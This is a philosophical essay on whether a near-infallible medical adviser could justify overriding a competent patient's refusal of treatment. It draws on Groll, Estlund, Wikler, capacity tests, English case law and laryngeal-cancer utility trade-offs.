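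A patient can ordinarily keep some control over her treatment by checking her doctor's reasoning, asking another doctor, arguing or refusing. If her adviser becomes far better than any human, she can no longer follow the reasoning, and a second human opinion is worth little. Arguing won't help much either, since she would lose whether or not the adviser was honest. But she can still refuse, because refusing takes no expertise. She then depends on refusal for nearly all her control, so losing it would leave her with less control than a patient who could still question her doctor.

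A gap in ability leads to domination only if people depend on the adviser and someone can impose the advice. The best chess programs are far stronger than any human player, but they have no power over anyone, because nobody has to play the moves they recommend. Patients do depend on their doctors, and anyone who wants to override their refusals because of the harm that deference does is asking for the advice to be imposed. So people who think that accuracy justifies force have the greatest need to answer this argument about domination.

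The encyclopedia's objection is that non-domination can't explain why closely supervised physicians need a patient's consent. Some hospitals may watch their staff so carefully that nobody could mistreat a patient and get away with it. Physicians there wouldn't have arbitrary control over anyone, even without a consent rule, but most people think they would still need permission to operate.

The objection can be answered on Pettit's definition, because the patient herself has to control the power, and a review board isn't accountable to her. But Estlund, restating Pettit's idea elsewhere in the same draft, adds that the dominating person could interfere "with impunity", which a good review board prevents. So the objection probably succeeds against the claim that non-domination fully explains today's consent rules. It is weaker when the adviser is nearly infallible, because the reviewers would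 be laypeople by comparison. They could learn from the records how earlier patients had fared, but they would struggle to tell whether the adviser was right, or honest, about the current patient.

### Two patients who refuse a feeding tube

Non-domination makes the veto more valuable as a safeguard. Many defenders of patients' rights want to make the stronger claim that the decision belongs to the patient even when she has nothing to guard against. Philosopher Daniel Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) gives the most careful account of what this means, using two invented patients.

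Bob has had a stroke, and without a feeding tube he won't get enough nutrition to survive. He understands that the operation to insert it has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that Bob's doctor may try to change his mind but may not operate without his consent.

Carl needs the same tube and also refuses. He is somewhat confused about where he is, doesn't properly grasp the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. He has never been competent to make medical decisions, so there is no earlier wish to follow. Suppose the person who decides for him declines the operation because Carl so clearly doesn't want it.

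Bob's doctor and Carl's surrogate could both say that they are acting on the patient's wish not to have surgery, but they would mean different things. Carl's surrogate is weighing what is good for Carl. Forcing the tube on him might do him more harm than good, and that risk is greater with a treatment such as dialysis, which needs the patient's cooperation for years. Groll also thinks that shaping one's own life can be part of living well, even for someone who isn't competent to make medical decisions. He calls a will like Carl's substantially decisive, meaning that it prevails only because following it is, on balance, best for that person. Bob's will is structurally decisive, meaning that it settles the matter and excludes appeals to his good, so his doctor can't answer his refusal by showing that the tube would help him.

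Better advice can change what should happen to Carl. A more accurate adviser might predict that his distress would pass within a week, and the expected medical benefit would then outweigh it. What should happen to Bob does not depend on weighing distress against benefit. Anyone who simply weighs the misery of a forced operation against its expected medical benefit is therefore thinking about every patient the way Carl's surrogate thinks about Carl.

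Groll then imagines a doctor who gives Bob what he wants for the wrong reason. She treats his wish as one part of his good, concludes that he is better off without the tube, and tells him that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob might well reply that it wasn't her decision to make. On most definitions she hasn't been paternalistic, because she hasn't gone against his will. Groll thinks she has, because on his definition a person acts paternalistically if she acts for someone's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive.

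His definition also covers a doctor who hides from Bob that he needs the tube and inserts it before he finds out, even though he has no view yet for her to go against. An adviser who could foresee illness early would have many chances to do this.

### Being right and being in charge

Groll explains the difference by comparing authority over what to believe with authority to make demands. The more independent reason someone has to think a claim false, the less reason she has to believe it because an expert asserts it. It makes no sense to say, "I know this is false, but the fact that you assert it gives me a reason to believe it." But Bob's doctor can sensibly say that no good will come of his demand and that she still has a reason to obey it. As advisers improve, their authority over belief becomes nearly complete, but Bob's authority to demand that nobody operate on him does not change.

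Enoch draws a similar contrast in a companion draft. Suppose a formula looks like a theorem to him, but a colleague who is much better at mathematics tells him it isn't one. It would be irrational to stick to his own view for the sake of thinking for himself. He compares doing so to judging a liquid's temperature with a finger instead of a thermometer. But it can make sense to choose one's own romantic partner even if someone else would choose better. Similarly, a patient can believe her surgeon and still refuse surgery without being inconsistent.

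Enoch thinks that if he were terrible at choosing partners and his mother could guarantee him lasting happiness, it might be rational to let her choose. This shows that people may trade sovereignty for other goods, but not that his mother may arrange the marriage over his protests.

Like Conly, Enoch denies that an accurate low opinion of someone's judgement wrongs that person. *Paternalism at a Distance* makes a related argument about public policy, that disrespect may accompany paternalism but doesn't have to. A near-infallible adviser's low opinion of lay judgement would usually be true, so if the wrong were holding an unfair opinion, it would disappear as he improved. On Enoch's view, the fault must lie in what the adviser does, and an accurate belief about a patient doesn't by itself permit him to act on it.

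The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Groll quotes, argues that a paternalist needn't be trying to help. It is enough that he acts because he knows better than another person about something she "has authority for doing herself", or because he could do it better. On this account, a surgeon who takes over a patient's decision can't excuse himself by saying that he knows better, however accurate his judgment is, because acting for that reason is what makes his behaviour paternalistic.

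Estlund calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He says that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he explains that he means the question seriously. Some people are legitimate bosses, but "because I know best" doesn't make them so. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is at least a better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a fair objection to majority rule, but it doesn't apply to a patient who refuses surgery, since she isn't claiming to outnumber anyone or trying to rule anyone else.

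Estlund's political argument is less useful here than his slogan. He says that even if the pope had "a pipeline to God's will", governments couldn't justify coercing atheists by appeal to Catholic doctrine, because reasonable people may doubt that the pope has one. Such doubts would be harder to call reasonable if anyone could check an adviser's record and find almost no mistakes. His point about doctors holds up better, because a patient may agree that her surgeon is an expert and still not have consented to the operation.

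Joel Feinberg took the strongest position, that a person's own good is never a valid reason to interfere with her voluntary choices about her own life. He compared her sovereignty to a nation's: an invasion wrongs a country even if the invaders would govern it better. On this view, being right about what is good for her doesn't entitle even an infallible adviser to override such a choice. Critics object that a choice that is just voluntary enough gets complete protection, while one that falls slightly short may get none.

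### Does competence come back in?

The simplest defence of Bob is that the decision is his by right. Groll calls this the authority account. Under the amended version, a person whose will is intact has authority over her own good, and others act wrongly if they act for her good without treating her will as structurally decisive. The account also explains why patients can veto treatment but can't order whatever they like. A doctor may have reasons for refusing to operate that are unrelated to the patient, such as a shortage of theatre time. Bob can demand only that she not refuse purely for his own good.

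Groll doubts that this is the whole truth, and gives two examples of company owners to explain why. Eleanor is thinking of banning trans fats from the staff cafeteria, purely for her employees' health. When she surveys them, they all oppose the ban, though not for any particularly good reasons. She introduces it anyway. Groll expects many people to find this unjustified, although they wouldn't object if she had done it to cut the company's health costs. Sarah Conly, who thinks governments should ban trans fats, would presumably side with Eleanor. Zella's employees ask her for the same ban because they think it would be good for them. She is persuaded and introduces it, but she doesn't believe she needed their permission.

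Groll thinks that Eleanor acts wrongly and Zella doesn't. But the two workforces have equally intact wills, and neither owner treats her employees' will as structurally decisive. So if authority explains why Eleanor acts wrongly, Zella acts wrongly too. Groll also finds it strange to talk about employees' rights over a cafeteria menu. A defender of the authority account could reply that Zella's ban is fine and only her attitude is wrong. Groll admits that some people will say this, but he prefers to keep his original judgements.

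He therefore proposes a "sound judgment" account. Paternalism towards someone with an intact will is wrong if it is motivated partly by the belief that the person will probably fail to exercise a capacity for sound judgement. Eleanor believes this about her employees and Zella doesn't. Carl's surrogate escapes blame because Carl lacks the capacity altogether and so can't fail to exercise it.

On this account, competence still matters, but only as a capacity that a person either has or lacks. Judging less well than her adviser doesn't count against her. Groll says that a paternalist needn't think the other person is judging very badly, only less well than the paternalist would. So an adviser who overrides Bob because he judges better than Bob does fits the description of wrongful paternalism exactly, however wide the gap between them.

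On the last two pages of the paper, Groll asks why this should be wrong when the paternalist's belief is justified. If Bob really is about to choose badly, why should it protect him that he could have chosen well? Groll calls this a hard question, says that answering it would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy, and sets it aside. This gap in his argument may not matter very often for ordinary doctors, whose confidence is sometimes misplaced. But a near-infallible adviser's belief would nearly always be justified, so the gap would affect almost everything he did.

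The sound judgment account also depends heavily on motive. Suppose a hospital routinely inserted a feeding tube in everyone who needed one, without forming any opinion about their judgment. It would be acting for Bob's good against his will, but not because it thought him likely to judge badly, so its action wouldn't be wrong on the sound judgment account. Groll isn't sure whether his account should replace the authority account or supplement it, and he concedes that it is less intuitive where someone clearly has a right to decide, and refusing surgery is about as clear a case as there is. The example of Eleanor and Zella may therefore be more relevant to cafeterias than to feeding tubes.

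Estlund gives competence a more explicit role. He thinks that even a right based on sovereignty has limits, since adults may stop small children from doing dangerous things. But he allows interference only when the person falls below some threshold of competence and interfering prevents sufficiently serious mistakes. He explicitly says that nobody may interfere with a quite competent person just because they are more competent than that person. On this view, the size of the gap matters only below the threshold, so a great deal depends on where hospitals and courts set that threshold.

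### Can autonomy explain the right?

Because Groll's question is unanswered, defenders of the veto have to fall back on the value of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives several reasons to doubt that autonomy can justify the veto. For example, a patient waiting for a transplant may decide, freely and with full information, that she wants the next available kidney, but that doesn't entitle her to jump the queue. So autonomy gives people a say only over matters that they have a right to settle, and that right may explain why doctors need consent without any appeal to autonomy.

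Overriding someone can also increase her autonomy. The philosopher David Velleman argued that removing the option of voluntary euthanasia could free patients from family pressure to take it. A doctor might remove it by forcibly injecting an antidote, which would violate the patient's consent. If autonomy were simply a quantity to increase, a near-infallible adviser would know when force would do so.

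Some violations barely involve the patient's choices. A surgeon seriously wrongs a patient if he takes advantage of her anaesthesia to try out an experimental procedure, even though she wasn't doing or deciding anything at the time. Conversely, a patient may consent without understanding because she couldn't be bothered to listen to a simple explanation. Her consent isn't very autonomous, but it is hard to blame the doctor for relying on it.

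It also doesn't help to say that deciding for oneself is always good for a person. Some Jehovah's Witnesses believe that they must refuse blood, but not that a forced transfusion would condemn them or damage their integrity. Such a transfusion would save their lives and might not blight them, but it would still clearly violate consent. The encyclopedia identifies no theory of well-being on which making one's own choices always makes life go better. Many bioethicists appeal instead to Immanuel Kant, but he wanted people to treat one another only in ways to which they could rationally consent, which is different from asking what they have actually agreed to. An adviser who always knew what it was rational to accept might meet Kant's standard rather well without asking for anyone's consent.

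Most people accept that the state may interfere with someone's choices to protect other people. Those who think it may never interfere for that person's own sake need to explain the difference, and *How wrong is Paternalism?* also objects that neither well-being nor autonomy explains it adequately.

These objections are serious, but they mostly apply to the strategy of treating autonomy as a good and deriving the veto from it. That strategy was always vulnerable to better advice, because a greater good can outweigh autonomy. The objections do less damage to someone who simply holds that each person has the final say over her own body, but she can offer little explanation of why that is so. According to the encyclopedia, if "autonomy" just means the area where a person has the final say, it can't explain why surgery falls inside that area and other matters fall outside. She might answer that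 every moral argument stops somewhere, and that a woman's say over her own body is a better place to stop than most. Many people would accept that answer when deferring does little harm. It is harder to say how many would accept it when a patient had refused a cure that was certain to work.

### A right that rests on results

We may be able to explain the right without making each refusal pass a test. A tennis umpire's call stands even when it is wrong, and players accept this because matches go better with umpires than without them. Hospitals might likewise have to respect each refusal, whatever its merits, because patients do better overall under a rule that lets them refuse. Groll points out that his argument leaves this possibility open. Bob's demand excludes appeals to his good when his doctor is deciding what to do, but the practice of giving patients this authority may still be justified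 by the good it does. Groll cites Mill as holding a similar view, and Feinberg and Stephen Darwall as critics.

Estlund describes the same structure in jury trials. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong. Nobody may take private revenge on a guilty man the jury acquitted, and the jailer may not free an innocent man it convicted. But the verdict has this authority partly because trials are fairly good at getting the right answer, and a jury that tossed a coin wouldn't deserve the same respect.

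An adviser's accuracy in a single case doesn't override a right of this kind, but if advisers are accurate enough in general, the right is no longer justified. Suppose again that patients choose correctly 60 per cent of the time, and that abolishing the veto would do the average patient 0.35 of the harm of a wrong choice, through fear, abuse and lost trust. If advisers are right 90 per cent of the time, deferring to patients does an average of 0.3 of that harm, so the veto is worth keeping. If they are right 99 per cent of the time, the figure is 0.39, and it isn't. As advisers improved between those two points, Bob's refusal would have counted fully until the practice lost its justification and then not at all, rather than counting for a little less each year.

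Exceptions to the practice might also appear before then. The encyclopedia mentions a theory on which the only reason for doctors to ask everyone for consent is that nobody can tell in advance which patients need to be asked. A near-infallible adviser might be able to tell. Hospitals could then keep asking most patients but not those the adviser picked out, and supporters of this theory would have no reason to object unless the exceptions frightened everyone else.

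Estlund's theory protects the practice more than the figures alone would. He claims only that democracy is better than chance at making laws, and the most accurate of the methods that people could generally accept from any reasonable point of view. If the same standard applied to medicine, an adviser's greater accuracy wouldn't be enough to displace the veto. People would also have to be able to accept an adviser who could operate on them against their will, and someone might reasonably reject that while believing everything the adviser said.

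Mill needs some protection of this sort more than Feinberg does. He was a utilitarian, who judged practices by their effects on people's happiness, and critics have long doubted that he could defend an absolute ban on paternalism on that basis. As long as doctors were often wrong, he could answer that people generally do better when they run their own lives. If an adviser were almost never wrong, Mill, unlike Feinberg, would have to show that the veto did enough good in other ways to outweigh the deaths it led to.

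## Could a wide enough gap make every adult count as incapable?

Nearly everyone who defends the veto gives it only to people who have capacity. Someone who wants an adviser to overrule patients can therefore argue, without attacking the veto, that ordinary adults are like children next to a good enough adviser.

A mother may have her six-year-old son vaccinated even if he screams that he doesn't want it. She would probably justify this by saying that she knows what is good for him and he doesn't. Suppose a machine judged her interests better than she does, and the gap was as wide as the one between her and her son. Her reason then seems to allow a doctor to vaccinate her on the machine's advice, even if she objects.

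The standard explanation for why paternalism is more acceptable toward children than adults is that children lack abilities that adults have. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, argues that this explanation is harder to defend than people usually assume. If parents may protect a child from the consequences of a poor choice, it isn't obvious why an adult whose choice would have the same consequences deserves less protection.

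### Judging worse than others, and judging too badly

In a 1979 article in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler compared two explanations of why others may restrict the freedom of people with mild intellectual disabilities. On the relative view, others may restrict a person's freedom because they are much more intelligent than he is. On the threshold view, they may do so only because he isn't intelligent enough to run his own life, and anyone who is may decide for himself, however intelligent others are. The relative view would therefore allow a sufficiently gifted person to restrict the freedom of most people who hold it.

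The relative view has odd results even without gifted strangers. If a shipwreck left a group of six-year-olds on an island with no adults, each child would gain a full right to refuse treatment, because nobody there would have much better judgment than she did. It seems more natural to say that the children still need someone to decide for them and no longer have anyone.

The political philosopher John Rawls described the structure of the threshold view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) using the idea of a range property, which things share equally even though they differ in the measurements that determine whether they have it. Every point inside a circle is equally inside it, although some points are nearer the centre. Rawls thought that people have an equal claim to justice because each has at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of her own good. If capacity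 to make medical decisions works the same way, then Groll's Bob, who understood the feeding tube he was refusing, counts as capable even if an adviser is better at making such decisions.

But people's positions inside the circle differ a great deal, so one could ask why only the boundary should count. The political philosopher Ian Carter, in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), answers that respecting people requires treating them as "opaque", which means attending only to their outward features as agents. A doctor who respected a patient in this way would ask whether she was able to decide and, if she was, wouldn't go on to grade her ability. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter adds that we can have reasons to look only at the shared property without denying that the differences exist. So a near-infallible adviser wouldn't have to pretend that the patient judged as well as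 he did.

Critics have worried that opacity respect would forbid everyday assessments of one another's abilities. A doctor, for example, can hardly explain a diagnosis without some idea of how much the patient understands. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), Carter replies by distinguishing two versions of his account. In the first, only the state must treat citizens as opaque. In the second, individuals must do so too, but only for the basic capacities that make someone an agent, while the state must also ignore some less basic ones. Both versions would let a doctor choose simpler words but would stop a court from ranking adults by intelligence before deciding whose refusals to honour.

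Philosophers use a similar threshold when they discuss dementia. Some think that the care instructions a woman wrote while she was well should govern her treatment after she develops Alzheimer's disease, partly because her earlier abilities were superior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories count that superiority only once her later abilities have fallen below a certain level. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin set that level at the loss of the ability to act out of genuine preference, character or conviction. Few people would say that a woman's instructions at 40 should bind her at 75 just because she reasoned faster at 40.

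This explains why people above the threshold might be equals, but not who belongs above it. Beings far superior to us could set a higher threshold, treat one another as opaque, and class the rest of us with six-year-olds. Defenders of the threshold view need to justify where they set it.

### Who decides how hard life is?

Wikler's explanation of where the line falls is unsettling because it depends on how the majority arranges society. In a later chapter, which Hanson (2009) quotes at length in *Future Incompetence*, Wikler remarks that some people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities don't seem dull to themselves on certain farms but do as soon as they move to the city. The majority arranges society to suit itself, and people who can't manage in it become incompetent and have their rights taken away for their own protection. Humane governments leave them as much free choice as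 they safely can. But Wikler says nobody supposes that everyone has a natural right to self-determination that would rule out every arrangement bad for less talented people.

He then imagines that only some people have greatly enhanced intelligence. He answers "In a word: yes" to the question of whether they would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons.

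The threshold view gives ordinary adults less protection than it appears to. The enhanced could build a world of contracts, pensions and treatments too complicated for anyone else to manage, and then supervise the people who couldn't cope, without claiming that the gap itself gave them authority. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a political version. Citizens already run democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand, and superenhanced beings might claim the same right to introduce institutions that shut ordinary adults out.

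Hanson uses Wikler's example to challenge paternalists, asking whether those who think superior minds justify ruling other people's lives would accept being ruled by future people with enhanced minds. This is a good test of sincerity, but a consistent paternalist could say yes. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) opposes Wikler's conclusion more directly. It argues that classical liberalism permits competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't permit enhanced people to do the same to people of normal ability. That reply works only if the meaning of competence stays fixed when society gets more demanding.

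According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, decision-making capacity depends on the complexity of the information a person has to process, so someone may lose the ability to make very complex medical decisions but still make everyday ones perfectly well. If medicine became complicated enough, perhaps everyone would be in that position.

But a decision can be simple even when the medicine behind it is complicated. A machine might design a cancer drug in a way no oncologist could follow, and the patient's choice could still be simple because she will almost certainly live with the drug and almost certainly die within a year without it. Thirty years earlier, she might have had to compare three mediocre treatments with different side effects and uncertain benefits, which is much harder. In this respect a wider gap can make patients more capable, because a reliable adviser can tell them plainly what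 will happen. Complexity is a more serious worry when several good treatments differ subtly, but then a patient who chooses badly also has less to lose.

The people who make life complicated can often make it simpler. A bank could cut a forty-page contract to four pages, and a city could put up clearer signs. If most adults fell below the threshold because of how others had designed their surroundings, that would be a reason to change the design before taking away anyone's rights. Wikler's example shows that there is no guarantee anyone would pay for the change.

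### A standard that rises with the stakes

Medical ethics already includes the most direct way for the gap to affect capacity, and an example shows why people wanted it. Doctors in the United States commonly assess capacity by checking whether a patient can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for her, and reason about her options. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) apply this test to an invented man, Medhi, who has moderate dementia and leukaemia. Medhi could join an early trial meant to find out what a drug does to the body. However often people explain this purpose to him, he is convinced that the drug will cure him. It seems right that he shouldn't decide about the trial alone.

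Medhi has also given blood for many years and wants to keep doing so. He understands what the needle involves and what the blood is for. But his clinic now offers plasma donation as an alternative, and he can't remember the difference for long enough to compare the two. The four-part test, applied strictly, would stop him from agreeing to give blood. Lowering the standard for every decision would let him give blood, but it might also let him join the dangerous trial.

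A sliding scale removes the need to choose between these results by requiring more ability when more is at stake. In 1985 the bioethicist James Drane proposed three levels. A patient who accepts a safe and effective treatment needs little more than awareness of what is happening. A patient facing an uncertain choice needs to understand the options. A patient who makes a dangerous choice that seems irrational to others has to show a deep appreciation of the decision and give reasons for it. In 1990 the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a continuous version, in which the standard depends largely on the expected harm to the patient from acting on her choice. They also wanted assessors to be more certain that a patient met the standard when the expected harm was greater.

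Suppose a man refuses an operation that would give him a 10 per cent chance of surviving his cancer. Thirty years later his son develops the same cancer and refuses a new treatment that would give him a 90 per cent chance. The son understands his situation as well as his father did and refuses for the same reasons. But his refusal is expected to do him nine times as much harm, so a sliding scale could find the father capable and the son incapable.

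More accurate advice would have a similar effect even if treatments stayed the same, because refusing advice does more harm on average when the adviser is more often right. A hospital using the scale might let most patients refuse a mediocre adviser's recommendations, but let only exceptional patients refuse those of a near-infallible adviser.

A defender of the scale could cap the required ability at a level that most adults can reach. That would help, but Buchanan and Brock also demand certainty. If an assessor had to be more and more certain that each person who refuses has that ability, eventually nobody might satisfy the assessor.

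### Can someone be capable of saying only yes?

Bromwich and Millum object that the sliding scale doesn't measure an ability. Someone who can juggle three balls may be unable to juggle four because four are harder to juggle, not because dropping them is more dangerous. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will save her life, and wants it for that reason. She can't follow the decision about an extra X-ray, which involves a small chance of catching a misdiagnosis, a tiny long-term cancer risk and an insurance payment. Under the sliding scale, she could be judged unable to decide about the surgery, which she understands, but able to decide about the X-ray, which she doesn't.

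Buchanan and Brock could answer that she is free to accept the surgery, since accepting it is safe, and only a refusal would require more ability. They do accept that a patient may be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. But if only one of her answers counts, she is hardly making a decision. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair pressed this kind of objection in 1991. In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, the psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert make the related argument that consenting to a treatment and refusing it require understanding and appreciating the same information, so doctors who regard her as competent to consent must also regard her as competent to refuse.

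The scale can also make it hard for people to say yes. Agreeing to join a trial of a dangerous experimental drug is the risky choice, so the standard for agreeing would have to be very high. If it rose far enough, hardly anyone could volunteer for the riskiest research, even among people who understood it well.

The argument for the scale is that assessors make mistakes, and some mistakes matter more than others. If a doctor isn't sure whether a patient understands that she will die without treatment, he should spend longer finding out than if she were refusing a vitamin tablet. Similarly, a bank looks harder at the signature on a large cheque without requiring better handwriting. The higher stakes justify checking more carefully whether the patient meets the standard, but not raising the standard.

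Several philosophers suspect that a doctor who uses the scale is weighing the harm of a refusal against the wrong of overriding it. If so, the doctor is practising hard paternalism but recording it as a finding about the patient's mind. Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients’ Decision-Making Competence*, credits Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp with first comparing competence to a gatekeeper. A test of competence should determine who is allowed to decide, but used this way it excludes patients because of what they are about to decide. Someone who believes, as Sarah Conly does, that a large enough benefit justifies overriding a refusal can defend that belief openly, so that patients at least know why they were overruled.

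### Being responsible for a choice

Bromwich and Millum replace the scale with two thresholds. They think competence consists of two rights, and that most theories are wrong to give both the same basis. The first is the power to permit things by consenting to them. The second is a claim that others not interfere with a person's decisions in order to benefit her.

Bromwich and Millum introduce the distinction through a real case from Iowa. Donna and Henry Rayhons married late in life, and she later developed severe dementia and moved to a nursing home. She was always pleased to see him, and he said that she sometimes initiated sex. A doctor at the home agreed with her daughter that she could no longer consent, and prosecutors later charged Henry with sexual abuse. A court acquitted him after they couldn't prove that any sex had taken place. Bromwich and Millum argue that Donna could consent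 if she could still value her marriage, meaning that she treated it as worthwhile and as a source of reasons. But if she could no longer be responsible for her actions, they argue, her carers still had to decide whether sex was in her overall interests.

The second threshold bears most on the veto. According to Bromwich and Millum, a person can overrule a paternalist if she can voluntarily take on a risk of harm, which requires the abilities that make people responsible for what they do. Responsibility justifies the threshold better than counting mistakes would. A woman who ignores a brilliant financial adviser and loses her savings is responsible for her loss, and she would be just as responsible if the adviser had never been wrong. If anything, a good warning makes it harder for her to blame someone else.

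A supporter of the argument from the gap could say that responsibility also comes in degrees, and that an adult's choices might seem as excusable to a vastly superior adviser as a child's tantrum. But that reasoning would also excuse adults from responsibility for many choices outside medicine. If the gap made an ordinary woman incapable of refusing surgery, it would be hard to hold her to her mortgage or imprison her for fraud, since a much better judge of her interests would probably have advised against both. It would be unfair for courts to keep holding her to an adult's responsibilities while denying her an adult's control over her own body.

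### Unwise decisions in English law

In English law, a wide gap on its own couldn't make anyone incapable. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults have capacity unless someone shows that they lack it. A hospital must show that the patient can't understand, retain, or use and weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate a decision, and that this is because of an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of her mind or brain. Judging less well than a machine is not such an impairment or disturbance. Section 1(4) also forbids treating a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

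The courts had taken a similar position before the Act. In *Re MB* (1997), a pregnant woman whose baby was in the breech position agreed to a caesarean but refused the anaesthetic because she was afraid of needles. The Court of Appeal affirmed that a woman with capacity may refuse treatment for rational or irrational reasons, or for no reason at all, even if she or her baby may die. But it held that panic had temporarily deprived this woman of capacity, so her doctors could go ahead. Since she wanted the operation and objected only to the needle, the result is easier to defend as soft paternalism than if she had refused the caesarean itself. The judges also accepted that decisions with graver consequences require greater competence, a principle very like the sliding scale.

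Five years later, in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a woman paralysed from the neck down asked her doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive, but they were unwilling. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, who had also sat in *Re MB*, held that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. The judge warned doctors not to confuse a patient's capacity with the nature of her decision, however grave its consequences, because an unusual decision may reflect different values. Another hospital later switched off the ventilator, and Ms B died.

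*King's College Hospital v C* (2015) is closer to the case of a patient who refuses very good advice. C had damaged her kidneys by taking an overdose. She refused the dialysis that was keeping her alive, although her doctors thought her kidneys would probably recover. She felt that her life had lost its "sparkle" and didn't want to grow old without it. Mr Justice MacDonald decided that the hospital hadn't proved she lacked capacity, and she died soon afterwards. He reasoned that she had considered her good prognosis and given it little weight, which is different from being unable to weigh it. On that reasoning, she would still have had capacity if her recovery had been certain, as long as she understood that it was.

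The word "weigh" is still a weak point in this protection. An assessor who thinks recovery obviously matters most may struggle to believe that a patient who gives it little weight has really considered it. The gynaecologist in the recent Irish case about a sixteen-year-old seems to have reasoned this way when she concluded that religious belief had clouded the girl's judgment. As treatments improve, doctors will think more refusals can only be explained by a failure to consider recovery.

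### Who gets assessed?

A patient can lose her veto only if someone questions her capacity. Fogal and Schwan say in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* that doctors presume adults have capacity unless there is good evidence against it, but that there often is, so assessments are very common. *Re MB*, *Ms B* and *King's College Hospital v C* all began with a patient whose doctors wanted her to accept treatment. A hospital has little reason to go to court over a patient who agrees, so these cases can't show how often disagreement leads to an assessment on an ordinary ward.

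If disagreement did prompt more assessments, that wouldn't necessarily be prejudice. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients lack capacity, and that half of those refuse whatever doctors offer. If 10 per cent of the other patients refuse a mediocre treatment, about 21 per cent of all refusers lack capacity. If only 1 per cent of the other patients refuse an excellent treatment, the share is about 72 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whenever better treatment persuades capable patients more than incapable ones, refusal becomes stronger evidence of incapacity, even though no one has raised the standard for capacity.

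This is a good reason to assess the capacity of people who refuse excellent treatment, but it doesn't justify assuming that they lack it, since more than a quarter of these refusers in the example have capacity. It is also a reason to worry about patients who agree, because half of the patients without capacity in the example accept whatever their doctors propose, and a ward that assesses only refusers would never find them.

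The burden of proof also becomes more important. Roberts (2017) proposes in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* that people should gain rights to non-interference by demonstrating their competence. A driving licence works like this, and it strongly protects people who have passed the test from later second-guessing. But if refusing a near-perfect treatment creates a strong suspicion of incapacity, a patient who has to demonstrate her competence starts at a disadvantage. C didn't have to prove capacity under the English Act.

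### Closing the gap in understanding

When a patient doesn't understand a decision, her doctor can often explain it better instead of making it for her. Under section 1(3) of the Mental Capacity Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps to help her, such as explaining it more clearly, have failed.

Many disability advocates want to go further and replace nearly all guardians' decisions with supported decision-making. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, explains that supporters may help a person understand complicated information, compare the risks and benefits of her options, or put her decision into words. She then makes the decision herself, and her will is what Groll calls structurally decisive.

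Advocates often rely on a social model of disability, on which much of the incapacity of people with cognitive disabilities comes from unjust or inconvenient social arrangements. Wikler's farm and city illustrate the same idea, but these advocates draw the more hopeful conclusion that better support could make nearly everyone capable.

Barclay thinks this goes too far for some people with profound lifelong disabilities. Treating every sign such a person gives as her authoritative decision may suggest that her life matters less than other people's, or that she has no inner life beyond what her supporters can interpret. Barclay argues that a guardian sometimes shows such a person more respect by deciding for her. This argument concerns people who may never be able to make the decision even with help, so it doesn't support overruling an ordinary patient who is merely less clever than her adviser.

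A wide gap could help ordinary patients. An adviser who knew far more than any doctor might also be far better at explaining, and could find the comparison that finally made a risk clear to a frightened patient. If the patient still refused, it would be harder to dismiss him as confused. But the same skill would make him easy to steer, because an adviser who could predict the effect of every explanation could pick the one that led to consent. This is a good reason to let patients choose who helps them decide, including someone other than the adviser making the recommendation.

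## Can an adviser know what is best for one particular person?

Comparing an adviser's accuracy with a patient's makes sense only if there is a right answer that both are trying to find. In many medical decisions, the right answer depends on what the patient cares about, so an adviser could predict every outcome correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

### Years of life or a voice

The classic example is cancer of the larynx, or voice box. *Speech and survival* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1981) examined the choice facing patients with a stage T3 tumour, which has paralysed the vocal cords but hasn't spread to neighbouring structures. At the time, about 60 per cent of patients were alive three years after a laryngectomy, an operation that removes the larynx and normal speech with it. Radiotherapy left speech normal or nearly normal, but only 30 to 40 per cent of patients lived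 for three years. The researchers asked 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 business executives) how much they valued a longer life and a normal voice. They then used expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, to work out which treatment suited each person. About 20 per cent of the volunteers would choose radiotherapy to keep their voices.

A simplified calculation shows why people with the same tumour might need different treatments. Surviving with a normal voice counts as 1, and surviving without one counts as *v*. If 60 per cent of patients survive after surgery to remove the larynx and 35 per cent survive after radiotherapy, surgery is worth 0.6*v* and radiotherapy is worth 0.35. Surgery is then better for anyone whose *v* is above about 0.58, such as an accountant who puts it at 0.9, and radiotherapy is better for everyone else, such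 as a singer who puts it at 0.5.

Even with a perfect forecast, the best choice can depend on *v*, the value the patient places on a year without her voice as a fraction of a year with it. Suppose an infallible adviser tells her that she will live for exactly ten years without her voice after surgery, or six with it after radiotherapy. She should have surgery only if *v* is greater than 0.6, and he can't learn *v* from a scan.

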